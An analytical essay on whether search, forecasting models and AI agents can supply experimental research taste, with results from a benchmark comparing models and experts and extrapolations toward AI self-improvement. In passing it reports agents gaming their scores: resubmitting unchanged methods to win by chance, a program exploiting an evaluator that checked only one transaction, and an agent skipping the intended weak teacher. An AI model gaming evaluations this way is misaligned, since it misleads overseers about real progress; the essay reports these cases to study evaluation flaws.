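Noise makes some useless ideas look good. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 ideas, of which 1% are useful, and the test passes every useful idea and 5% of the useless ones. About 60 ideas will pass, and 50 of them will be useless. If better taste raised the share of useful ideas to 3.7%, 37 useful ideas and 48 useless ones would pass. The lab would find more useful ideas and could also put more trust in each pass. Luck also inflates the top score. If 150 methods are equally good, the best score will still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their results, and some of their agents tried to exploit it. Among 1,601 proposed methods, the researchers caught 39 cases of cheating, including 26 in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

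A lab can deal with this kind of noise by repeating the test on the 60 ideas that passed. That would take only 6% more experiments and leave about two or three useless ideas alongside the ten useful ones. METR told its agents to use few runs when exploring and eight to confirm promising changes.

Repetition doesn't help when a small experiment gives the wrong answer every time. Suppose one change saves 10% of training compute at any size, while another saves 5% in a small model and 50% in a large one. A search on small models will reliably choose the first change, even though the second is better for large models. Anthropic may have run into a version of this problem when it tried one of its agents' best methods from April on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to weak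 signals from the larger model, and suspect they hadn't found the right way to extract those signals. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

Testing at full scale would solve this problem but remove the advantage of search, because a lab that has the budget for three large runs can't use one on an idea with a 1% chance of success. Slow feedback causes similar trouble even when models are small. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures may appear only while an agent works for days, so each test would take far longer than 30 minutes. They suggest training a model to forecast which methods will work and using it to filter ideas before testing.

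Search is also good at finding flaws in the score. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to schedule 100 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The best program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result because it scheduled only one transaction, and the evaluator didn't check for the other 99. The search method that produced this program found the trick in only two of its 40 runs. At that rate, a single run has a 5% chance of finding it, and 14 runs have about an even chance. A score that is safe to use for ten attempts may therefore be unsafe for ten thousand, because more attempts make finding a flaw more likely, just as they do for good ideas.

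Anthropic's agents did similar things in April. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, without using the weak teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries, but they had to recognise them first. Chen and colleagues made such shortcuts harder by using several benchmarks per problem, keeping another hidden and rejecting methods that damaged the model's general abilities. Optimising for only one benchmark did not produce methods that generalised.

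Some goals have no adequate score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to judge, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Running more agents would then increase the amount of convincing work without guaranteeing that more of it was right.

### Whether the search is still narrow

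By the definition of a narrow optimizer, what matters is who set the search space and the score. In all of these projects, people set both:

| Project | What people set | What the search could change |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The problem, a starting program and the evaluator | The program's code |
| Autoresearch | The measure and the training time | One training script |
| METR's NanoGPT runs | The chips, data and target loss | The training recipe |
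| Anthropic's April study | The two models, the datasets, the score and vague starting directions | How the strong model learned from weak labels |
| Chen and colleagues | The bad behaviours, benchmarks, training budget and forbidden data | The training method and permitted data |

The researchers in the April study proposed research directions, but they also chose the problem and the measure of success, and put considerable effort into datasets that the agents couldn't easily exploit. In his newsletter *Import AI*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes proposing directions as the only meaningful human role in the study, which leaves out a lot of this work.

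*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaEvolve a "generalist" compared with AlphaTensor, an earlier system built specifically to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve can work on many kinds of problem, but its user has to supply a new evaluator for each one, so it is a general tool for building narrow optimizers. The same is true of Anthropic's agents, although they had far more freedom within the space people gave them.

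The language model's broad knowledge still matters, because it largely determines the success rate. If random edits to a training script improved it once in a million attempts, a 50% chance of at least one success would require about 693,000 runs, or more than six years at five minutes each. At autoresearch's 3% success rate, it would take about two hours. In this illustration, the model's knowledge of code and machine learning raises the success rate by a factor of roughly 30,000, which is far larger than the 3.7-fold gap between human researchers. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve and two of its successors report their results with frontier models.

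These experiments show that a system that knows enough to propose plausible ideas can often make up for mediocre choices among them, provided that each test is small and the score is sound. They don't show that search can replace taste entirely. Lion and the Atari learning rule suggest that the knowledge need not come from a language model if people build enough of it into the search space. Neither kind of search needed a general AI researcher to choose the next experiment. The April agents needed people to point them in different directions, but in August the agents did as well with their own directions as with those of experienced researchers.

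## Can a narrow model learn to predict which experiment will work?

A lab can't test hundreds of ideas when each test is a long training run, but it can forecast their results and run only the most promising. If selecting experiments is mostly forecasting, a system trained only to forecast could do it without choosing the research problem or acting on its own.

### The most informative experiment

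Statisticians have had a rule for choosing experiments since 1956, when Dennis Lindley proposed a way to measure the information an experiment provides. A researcher who follows the rule runs the experiment with the highest expected information gain per unit of cost. The expected information gain of an experiment *e* is the uncertainty that its result removes on average:

EIG(*e*) = H(*θ*) − Σ P(*y* | *e*) × H(*θ* | *y*, *e*)

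Here *θ* is the unknown truth, *y* is a possible result, and the sum is over all possible results. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each competing hypothesis. Entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when one hypothesis is certain.

In the data-selection task, suppose the model does badly on Zulu and the researcher thinks two explanations are equally likely. Either the model memorised the small Zulu pool after too many passes, or the pool contains pages in other languages. The researcher could train again with fewer passes, or remove the suspicious pages and train again:

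| | Fewer passes | Remove suspicious pages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the loss falls if the model memorised the pool | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that the loss falls if the pages are wrong | 40% | 90% |
| Average uncertainty left afterwards | 0.88 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.12 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Cost | 2 chip-hours | 3 chip-hours |
| Gain per chip-hour | 0.06 bits | 0.18 bits |

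With fewer passes, the loss falls 60% of the time. If it falls, the probability of memorisation rises to 67%, and if it doesn't, the probability drops to 25%. Either result leaves a lot of uncertainty about memorisation, so removing the pages is the better experiment even though it takes more resources.

To use the rule, the researcher has to list the hypotheses and their probabilities, the possible experiments and their costs, and the chance of each result under each hypothesis. A mistake in the list can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion. For example, if the real problem is that 12 million tokens of Zulu are too few, removing pages will probably not help, and the researcher will wrongly become 90% sure that the problem is memorisation. The formula also gives a bit of information about a trivial question the same value as a bit about an important one.

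A trained predictor can supply one item on this list, the likely result of each experiment. An experiment provides no information if its result is certain in advance, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat prediction as a way to save compute for experiments with uncertain outcomes. Most of the predictors below are meant to find the idea that will score highest, which is a simpler aim than the formula's.

### Predictors trained on results

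The narrowest predictors work only from numbers, and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) lists several kinds. Scaling laws predict a model's final loss from its size and the amount of training data, but only after someone has completed a series of smaller runs. Other methods extrapolate a run's learning curve from its early part, so the run must already have started. None of these can compare two ideas that nobody has tried.

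A language model can at least read a description of an untried idea. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked both experts and a language model to compare AI research ideas, and the experts did no better than chance. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, left the results out of the descriptions, and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it summaries of related papers found by a search program. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

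The trained system was right on 77% of the test pairs. A correct choice counted only if the system made it again when the two ideas appeared in the opposite order, so guessing at random both times would score 25%. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored 52% with the same search program. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering did not help, perhaps because its reasoning on this task was already poor.

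Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 harder pairs, with five experts on each topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, while the system was right on 64.4%. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic, picked in hindsight, would have raised the experts' score to 60%.

The system judged 29 pairs correctly, and the experts judged 22 correctly. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a researcher would spend before starting a project.

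Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Because the ideas were unpublished, the model could not have already read the results, but a score like this on so few cases is weak evidence of skill. If most of the new ideas failed, a rule that always picked the baseline might have done as well.

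A predictor might also rely on shortcuts that have little to do with whether an idea works. Wen and colleagues checked whether the system favoured newer or longer ideas, and whether adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas would mislead it, and found at most a slight bias. They then had a language model propose other shortcuts and tested 289 of them, such as preferring ideas with more complex mathematics. On average, accuracy was 81% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% where it gave the wrong one. So the system probably relies partly on such shortcuts but still does fairly well when they favour the wrong idea. Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out other shortcuts.

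Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar accuracy from much smaller models. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. The trained model picked the better idea in 71% of pairs with similar scores and in about 85% of pairs with scores further apart.

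Accuracy was much lower in unfamiliar areas. On benchmarks outside NLP, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best of their models reached 49%, compared with 46% for GPT-5 and 25% expected from guessing, so training had lost most of its advantage. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the same model reached 67.5%. Its explanations were often superficial, and sometimes an idea was called better because it was more recent, even when the descriptions had no dates.

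General models have improved since these experiments began. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five general models, without special training, to forecast the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would go up or down for 82% of the changes. This was easier than choosing between two serious proposals, because half of the changes were meant to make the score worse. The models were less reliable at identifying the changes with large effects, which are the ones a lab most needs to find.

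### Predictors trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. Their best model picked the more cited paper 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It did equally well on papers from 2025, after the training period. A version trained only on computer science also improved at judging mathematics and physics papers.

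This model reads titles and abstracts, and abstracts usually report how well a method worked. So it mostly predicts how other researchers will receive a finished result, but a lab choosing an experiment doesn't have a result yet. Tong and colleagues also trained a second model to propose ideas that the first would score highly. Other language models rated these ideas above the untrained model's about four times out of five, but nobody ran the experiments to see whether the ideas worked.

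*TastyBench*, an early-stage benchmark of research taste, found much less predictive ability. It ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting the order from descriptions that left out the results. The task was also harder because every paper had at least 20 citations and they all covered similar work, while Tong and colleagues used pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other.

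*TastyBench* has no human baseline, so the low scores don't show that the models have worse taste than people. Reviewers' scores for accepted NeurIPS papers didn't correlate with later citations either.

Citations are a poor measure of how useful an experiment is to a lab. A survey of a popular topic may get hundreds of citations without making any model better, while a trick that saves a company 5% of its training compute may get none because the company keeps it secret. Citations may also reflect an author's prestige or access to compute, as *TastyBench* acknowledges. Tong and colleagues' model was even better at predicting online attention, at 86%, which suggests that it had partly learned what people like to talk about.

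### How much taste a filter adds

Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and a filter that is right 64.4% of the time on good and bad ideas alike. About 64 good ideas and 320 bad ones pass. The share of good ideas rises from 10% to 16.7%, so each experiment is 1.7 times as likely to succeed. More accurate filters do better:

| Accuracy of the filter | Share of passing ideas that are good | Gain over no filter |
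|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | None |
| 64.4% | 16.7% | 1.7 times |
| 77% | 27% | 2.7 times |
| 84% | 37% | 3.7 times |

The gain in the last row matches the AI Futures Project's 3.7-fold gap between top and median researchers. If only 1% of ideas are good, the same gain requires about 79% accuracy. The filter also rejects 36 of the 100 good ideas, which matters little to a lab that has more ideas than it can test.

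This calculation assumes that accuracy on pairs carries over to single ideas. It may not, because knowing which of two bad ideas is better doesn't help the lab. The 33 unpublished ideas come closest to testing this directly, because the system had to predict whether each idea would beat its baseline. It was right on 63.6% of them, almost the same as its accuracy on the experts' pairs.

The calculation could also be too pessimistic, because a lab can be more selective with a predictor that ranks ideas than with a filter that passes 38% of them. If both the quality of ideas and the predictor's estimates follow bell curves, being right on 64.4% of randomly chosen pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between estimated and actual quality. Among the top tenth of ideas ranked by such a predictor, about 29% would be good, a 2.9-fold gain. Under the same assumptions, a 3.7-fold gain would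 require being right on only about 69% of pairs. But the pairs in these studies come from published papers and leaderboards, and are not a random sample of the ideas a lab would consider.

Bansal and colleagues use a similar model to estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would have about 70% of the best idea's advantage over a random pick. With 16 ideas, the best would on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the top-ranked one about 1.2. A lab with compute for only one experiment would therefore get most of the benefit of testing all 16 by testing the top-ranked idea.

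These gains are relative to choosing at random. A median researcher already rejects many bad ideas, so a filter that rejects the same ones would improve their choices much less.

### General knowledge and local records

Most of these predictors start from general language models, so their success might depend on the broad knowledge that people who argue for a general AI researcher consider necessary. Wen and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on the same 6,000 pairs. Its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more about recent AI research.

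Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, compared a general model with predictors that are narrow in every sense. They collected 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models. One narrow predictor, nearest neighbours, forecasts the effect of a change from the most similar changes in the records. The other, ridge regression, fits a weighted sum of a change's features. The general model was Claude Opus 5, which made forecasts with and without the records. The scores below are average rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation:

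| Predictor | Records from the same set-up | Records from other set-ups only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The two columns cover different experiments, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. With records from the same set-up, the simple predictors ranked changes slightly better than a frontier model without records. So a narrow predictor can be useful for choosing experiments on a problem a lab has already studied at length. In a new set-up, the simple predictors were much worse than the frontier model.

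For example, nearest neighbours predicted that a variant of Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, would improve a model because Muon had improved several others in the records. But that model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records, presumably because it could take into account that the model already used Muon.

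Records still helped the general model more than extra reasoning did. Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models in one set-up, and the weakest model with records ranked changes better than the strongest without them. In simulated research projects with 24 experiments each, records from the same set-up increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and records from other set-ups by 11.6%.

Broad knowledge therefore seems valuable mainly when the set-up is new. But the knowledge in question is of AI research, and the systems that had it made forecasts without choosing the problem or running experiments. Proposals for non-agentic scientific AI describe this kind of role. This counts against the fourth step of the argument, because a system can help choose experiments without being a general AI researcher.

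### Learning from a field's past

Published results are a biased sample of experiments. Authors rarely describe ideas that failed completely, and they have reason to put more effort into their own method than into the baselines. A predictor trained on papers may therefore learn to choose between two reasonable methods without learning to recognise an idea that will fail completely.

A lab's own records don't have this problem if they include failed experiments. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 497,056 runs of machine-learning programs, including runs that crashed. The model reads a program and predicts what it will print, including any errors and the final score. It was right on 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models that didn't have this training. But the new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training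 runs. Copying the score of the most similar program in the records came within 5% of the true score 56% of the time, compared with 78% for the trained model.

Records of large experiments take much more computing time to produce. Wang and colleagues' 2,653 experiments took about 172,000 chip-hours, or about 65 chip-hours each, even though most of their models were tiny by commercial standards. But a predictor may not need many records. In the team's experiments on teaching a model to code, 34 records raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

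The field may also change in ways that the records don't cover. Wen and colleagues tested their system on ideas only a year or so newer than its training data. In Mule and colleagues' main data, the training and test ideas came from similar years, so their 77.1% accuracy is weak evidence of how well their system would predict future results. Their test outside NLP used papers from 2024 onwards, so the fall in accuracy could come from the new subjects, the newer papers or both. No study has tested a predictor across a change as large as the move from LSTMs to transformers.

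Successful predictions can make old records less useful. Once a lab adopts an improvement, similar ideas offer smaller gains, as the Muon example shows. The lab then needs new experiments to keep the predictor up to date, but if it tests only the ideas the predictor ranks highly, it won't learn which rejected ideas would have worked.

Ko and colleagues partly address this by using the model's confidence. Their search runs a program when the model's prediction has low confidence, and one version gives uncertain programs a bonus when choosing among candidates. This resembles the information-gain rule, but uses a rough measure of uncertainty instead of a full list of hypotheses. The method doesn't help when a high-confidence prediction is wrong, which is likely to be most common for ideas unlike anything in the model's records.

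## How do AI systems compare with experts at designing experiments?

P-Zero Research released *TasteVal* in October 2026 to compare AI systems with experts on every part of experimental taste, from designing an experiment and predicting its result to using that result to plan the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn know of no earlier benchmark that separates this skill from coding and also scores it by the experiments' results.

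### Eight private tasks

The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep private so that models can't learn the answers in training. The multilingual data-selection problem is an example they wrote but left out of the test. The real tasks include choosing pre-training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist malicious prompts. In every task, the best possible score is far above what experts reach, so the benchmark can measure models that are better than people.

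The model or person under test acts as the Researcher and describes one experiment at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 always acts as the Coder, which runs the experiment on a single H100 and reports back. Other AI models, called monitors, check that both sides follow the rules that separate taste from implementation. A run lasts until the Researcher has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed. The Researcher sees each submission's score on one set of data, but the final result comes from another set whose scores stay hidden.

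Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each had research experience related to their task and spent 4 to 16 hours reading the literature before starting. The experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

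Each of 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, made six attempts at each task. A model's result is the average of its attempts, whereas the baseline is the best result from about three people.

### How the compute multiplier works

The compute multiplier is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score, divided by the compute the tested researcher needs to reach the same score. Suppose the score is a loss, so lower is better. The best expert reaches 3.6 at the end of the 40 hours, while a model reaches 3.6 after 20 hours and finishes at 3.4. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the two at 3.6, the worse of the final scores, because both reached it. The model's compute multiplier is therefore 40/20, or 2.

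They also calculate a performance multiplier, which doesn't depend on how long the work took. The naive submission scores 0 and the expert's final submission scores 1, so this model scores (4.0 − 3.4)/(4.0 − 3.6), or 1.5.

If a weaker model finished at 3.8, and the expert had passed 3.8 after 4 hours, the model's compute multiplier would be 4/40, or 0.1, but its performance multiplier would be 0.5. The same result can therefore look like a tenth of an expert's efficiency or half of an expert's achievement.

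This comparison does not work for models much weaker or stronger than the expert, because a very weak model may never match the expert's first submission and a very strong one gets no credit for surpassing the expert's last. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points, compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, and convert the results to human units.

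A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. This isn't equivalent to reaching it in the same time with half as many chips, because a researcher who runs experiments one after another can learn from each before choosing the next. The multiplier excludes the computing a model uses to think.

### Results

The table shows some of the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

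| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
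| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 beat the experts by more than chance could easily explain. Its interval is still wide, mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. On the remaining seven, Opus 5.5 scored 2.25, almost the same as its score on all eight.

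The AI Futures Model's figures give a rough idea of what 2.3 means. In that model, if each task had three experts who were typical researchers at a leading AI company, the best of the three would on average have about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. Opus 5.5 would then have about 3.3 times the median (interval 1.6 to 6.3), not far below the 3.7 of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile. This assumes that the best expert on each task won entirely through taste, but luck probably played some part.

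An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5, including about $100 for the chip, and $9,123 with an expert, mostly for salary. A lab could therefore pay for about 32 runs by the model for the price of one by an expert. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert for less money throughout, so METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with an agent, has no definite value on those tasks.

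The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). It rose about eightfold from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, which were released less than ten months apart. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a change in the trend at each model's release and found the clearest one at GPT-5.2. The change also appears in most of their checks, including one that compares every model directly with the experts. The evidence for it is weakest when they exclude the two newest models, in which case it appears in 82% of their resampled datasets. They are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier.

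### Why final scores did not accelerate

The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in December 2025. Both trends can hold because progress on a task slows as a run continues. A researcher may improve the score a lot in an hour early in a run, but near the end a slightly better score may take another ten hours. A slightly better final score therefore corresponds to a large saving in compute.

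The table shows that the performance and compute multipliers can rise by different amounts. GPT-5's performance multiplier was 2.4 times o1's, but its compute multiplier was 1.7 times o1's. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 13% while the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold.

Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the shape of these curves. As models approach and pass the experts, steady growth in their final scores can make the compute multiplier grow faster and faster. The compute savings are real, but they don't show that the models' underlying research ability began to improve nearly five times as fast in December 2025.

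Final scores may also have accelerated without the test detecting it. A break in their trend again fits best at the release of GPT-5.2, but a break that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time. The 95% interval for the 14.6-month doubling time is 8.4 to 29.8 months.

The trend in the compute multiplier matters more to a lab that wants to reach a known level of improvement sooner or free up chips for other experiments. The trend in final scores matters more to a lab that has already spent heavily on a problem and needs a result better than anyone has achieved. Opus 5.5's average final score was only 14% above the best experts'.

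### What kind of ideas the models had

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, by how original they were:

- **Tuned** submissions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with better settings.
- **Composed** submissions combine several published methods in a way that nobody has published.
- **Modified** submissions change the structure of at least one published method.
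- **Invented** submissions contain at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 others from the most successful runs. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from better runs were composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the 2026 models.

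The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. So the result shows that doing well on these tasks, at least within 40 hours of computing, takes skill in selecting and combining known methods. It doesn't show that people have an inventive ability that the models lack. Thirty submissions are also too few to rule out occasional inventions by any one model. If one in ten of a model's submissions were inventions, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none in thirty.

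This matters for forecasts because the gains so far may be the shallow and moderate kind that agents already find by search. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the three-month doubling could slow if further gains require deeper ideas.

The models also handled evidence differently from the experts. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run. If the score typically varied by 0.01, they later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while experts usually changed one thing at a time.

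Experts were also quicker to stop unpromising experiments, cancelling an average of 5.4 per run, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5 and 0.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The models therefore reached expert scores despite weaker habits in interpreting results, which is one part of experimental taste. Because TasteVal's scoring is deliberately precise, these habits would hurt a lab more on problems with more noise or longer runs.

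Newer models make better use of long runs. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often settled on their first working approach and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings.

### Taking away the score

One of the main differences between a benchmark and ordinary research is that a benchmark has a clean score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher was told the goal but not how its work was scored. It also no longer had access to the validation data or to its scores while it worked.

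Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. For Opus 5.0, the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 80% to a slight gain. The experts in the baseline worked with the score, so the lower multipliers understate how the models would compare with people working without it.

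In almost every run, both models built a test of their own. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the final result poorly.

This matters for the claim that important research choices have no score, because an AI system can sometimes create one. The stronger model seemed better at this. But the task description specified the desired result. Building a proxy score for a known goal is easier than deciding that the goal is worth pursuing or noticing that a popular benchmark measures the wrong thing.

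### Coding, thinking and forecasting

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether taste depends on close contact with the code by having Opus 4.8 both design the experiments and write the code. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The ratio of the second to the first is 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

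When it did both jobs, Opus 4.8 cost about half as much per run and launched roughly three times as many training runs. It was also slightly more likely to follow up on random changes in the score. The extra experiments gave it no measurable advantage, and may not have made up for the difference in how it chose and checked them.

More thinking seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to generate 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. On six tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more in total, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is wide enough to include no improvement. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, listed conditions for stopping an experiment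 early and searched the literature more widely.

A lab could therefore spend computing on thought to save computing on experiments, which would pay off most when each experiment is large.

Progress in forecasting results has been much slower. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, given the results of earlier experiments in the same run. They divided each error by how much the score had typically changed between experiments in that run, so a forecast that was off by 0.01 when the typical change was 0.02 counted as an error of 0.5.

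Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61, and randomness in training prevents an error below about 0.21. Models have closed about half of this gap, but their error falls by only about 0.05 a year. On that trend, they would close 90% of the gap in late 2030.

Forecasting error probably fell by about 0.04 over the roughly ten months in which the compute multiplier rose eightfold. This makes it less likely that choosing experiments mostly consists of forecasting their results. Either small gains in forecasting save a great deal of compute, or most of the multiplier's rise came from something else, such as proposing better experiments. A narrow predictor would help with forecasting but would not propose experiments.

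### Two forecasts, recalculated

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced expert guesses about taste in two takeoff models with figures based on their own results. They call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Both calculations use the rate at which the compute multiplier grows with general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

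In the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 points. With 4.6 points instead, the chance of a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that it arrives before 2030 goes from 46% to 69%. This calculation assumes that:

- taste improves as fast with general capability in frontier research as it does on TasteVal
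- the rate since December 2025 continues throughout the forecast
- abilities that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

TasteVal gives a reason to expect faster progress than before, but even if all four assumptions hold, its measurement is too imprecise to rule out the earlier estimate. The 95% interval for a doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo was already using.

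The other calculation adds taste to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself above a threshold of 0.154 per index point. A doubling of taste every 4.6 points contributes ln(2)/4.6, or 0.151, in proportion to how much of the budget goes to experiments. The condition becomes:

0.151*e* + *γa* > 0.154

Here *e* is the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments, *a* is the share that goes to running AI researchers, and *γ* is the return to better AI labor, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. If half the budget goes to each and *γ* is 0.2, the left side is 0.176, so progress sustains itself. Jaffe and Sherburn find that this happens with almost any split once *γ* is above about 0.21.

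This result assumes that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as on TasteVal, that the existing estimate of *γ* doesn't already include experimental taste, and that AI directs all the experiments with no money going to human researchers. If human researchers received a third of the budget, experiments 30% and AI researchers the rest, the left side would be about 0.12, which is below the threshold. If there were no human researchers but taste doubled every 8.8 points, the even split would give 0.14, also below the threshold.

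Taste alone is not quite enough in this model, since 0.151 is just under 0.154 even when experiments take the whole budget. The calculation depends on combining good experiments with much better AI labor.

### Taste or optimizing a metric?

One objection is that TasteVal measures how well a system optimizes a number, which agents were already known to do well. In the newsletter *AI #189*, thezvi expresses a similar reservation, that AIs are good at "the type of research taste we can measure". The criticism is partly right under the definition of a narrow optimizer, because someone else chose each problem, its rules and its score, and the models improved the score.

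Opus 5.5 got its results without trying far more things than the experts. It proposed about 24 experiments per run, while the experts proposed about 49. Some of the model's experiments contained several training runs, so the difference in actual trials is smaller, but both had the same 40 hours on the same chip. Experimental taste means getting more from a fixed amount of experimenting. It is compatible with optimizing a metric, and most of the daily work of improving a language model involves metrics.

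The objection is stronger against broader conclusions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, treats TasteVal as a sign that AI systems are becoming more creative. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he moved his estimate of when AI will probably be able to build its own successors from 2028 to 2027, partly because of the benchmark. He also cites recent results in mathematics, which may be better evidence of creativity than a test in which no model invented a method. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) notes that the models didn't have to train a new AI or decide how to change their own design.

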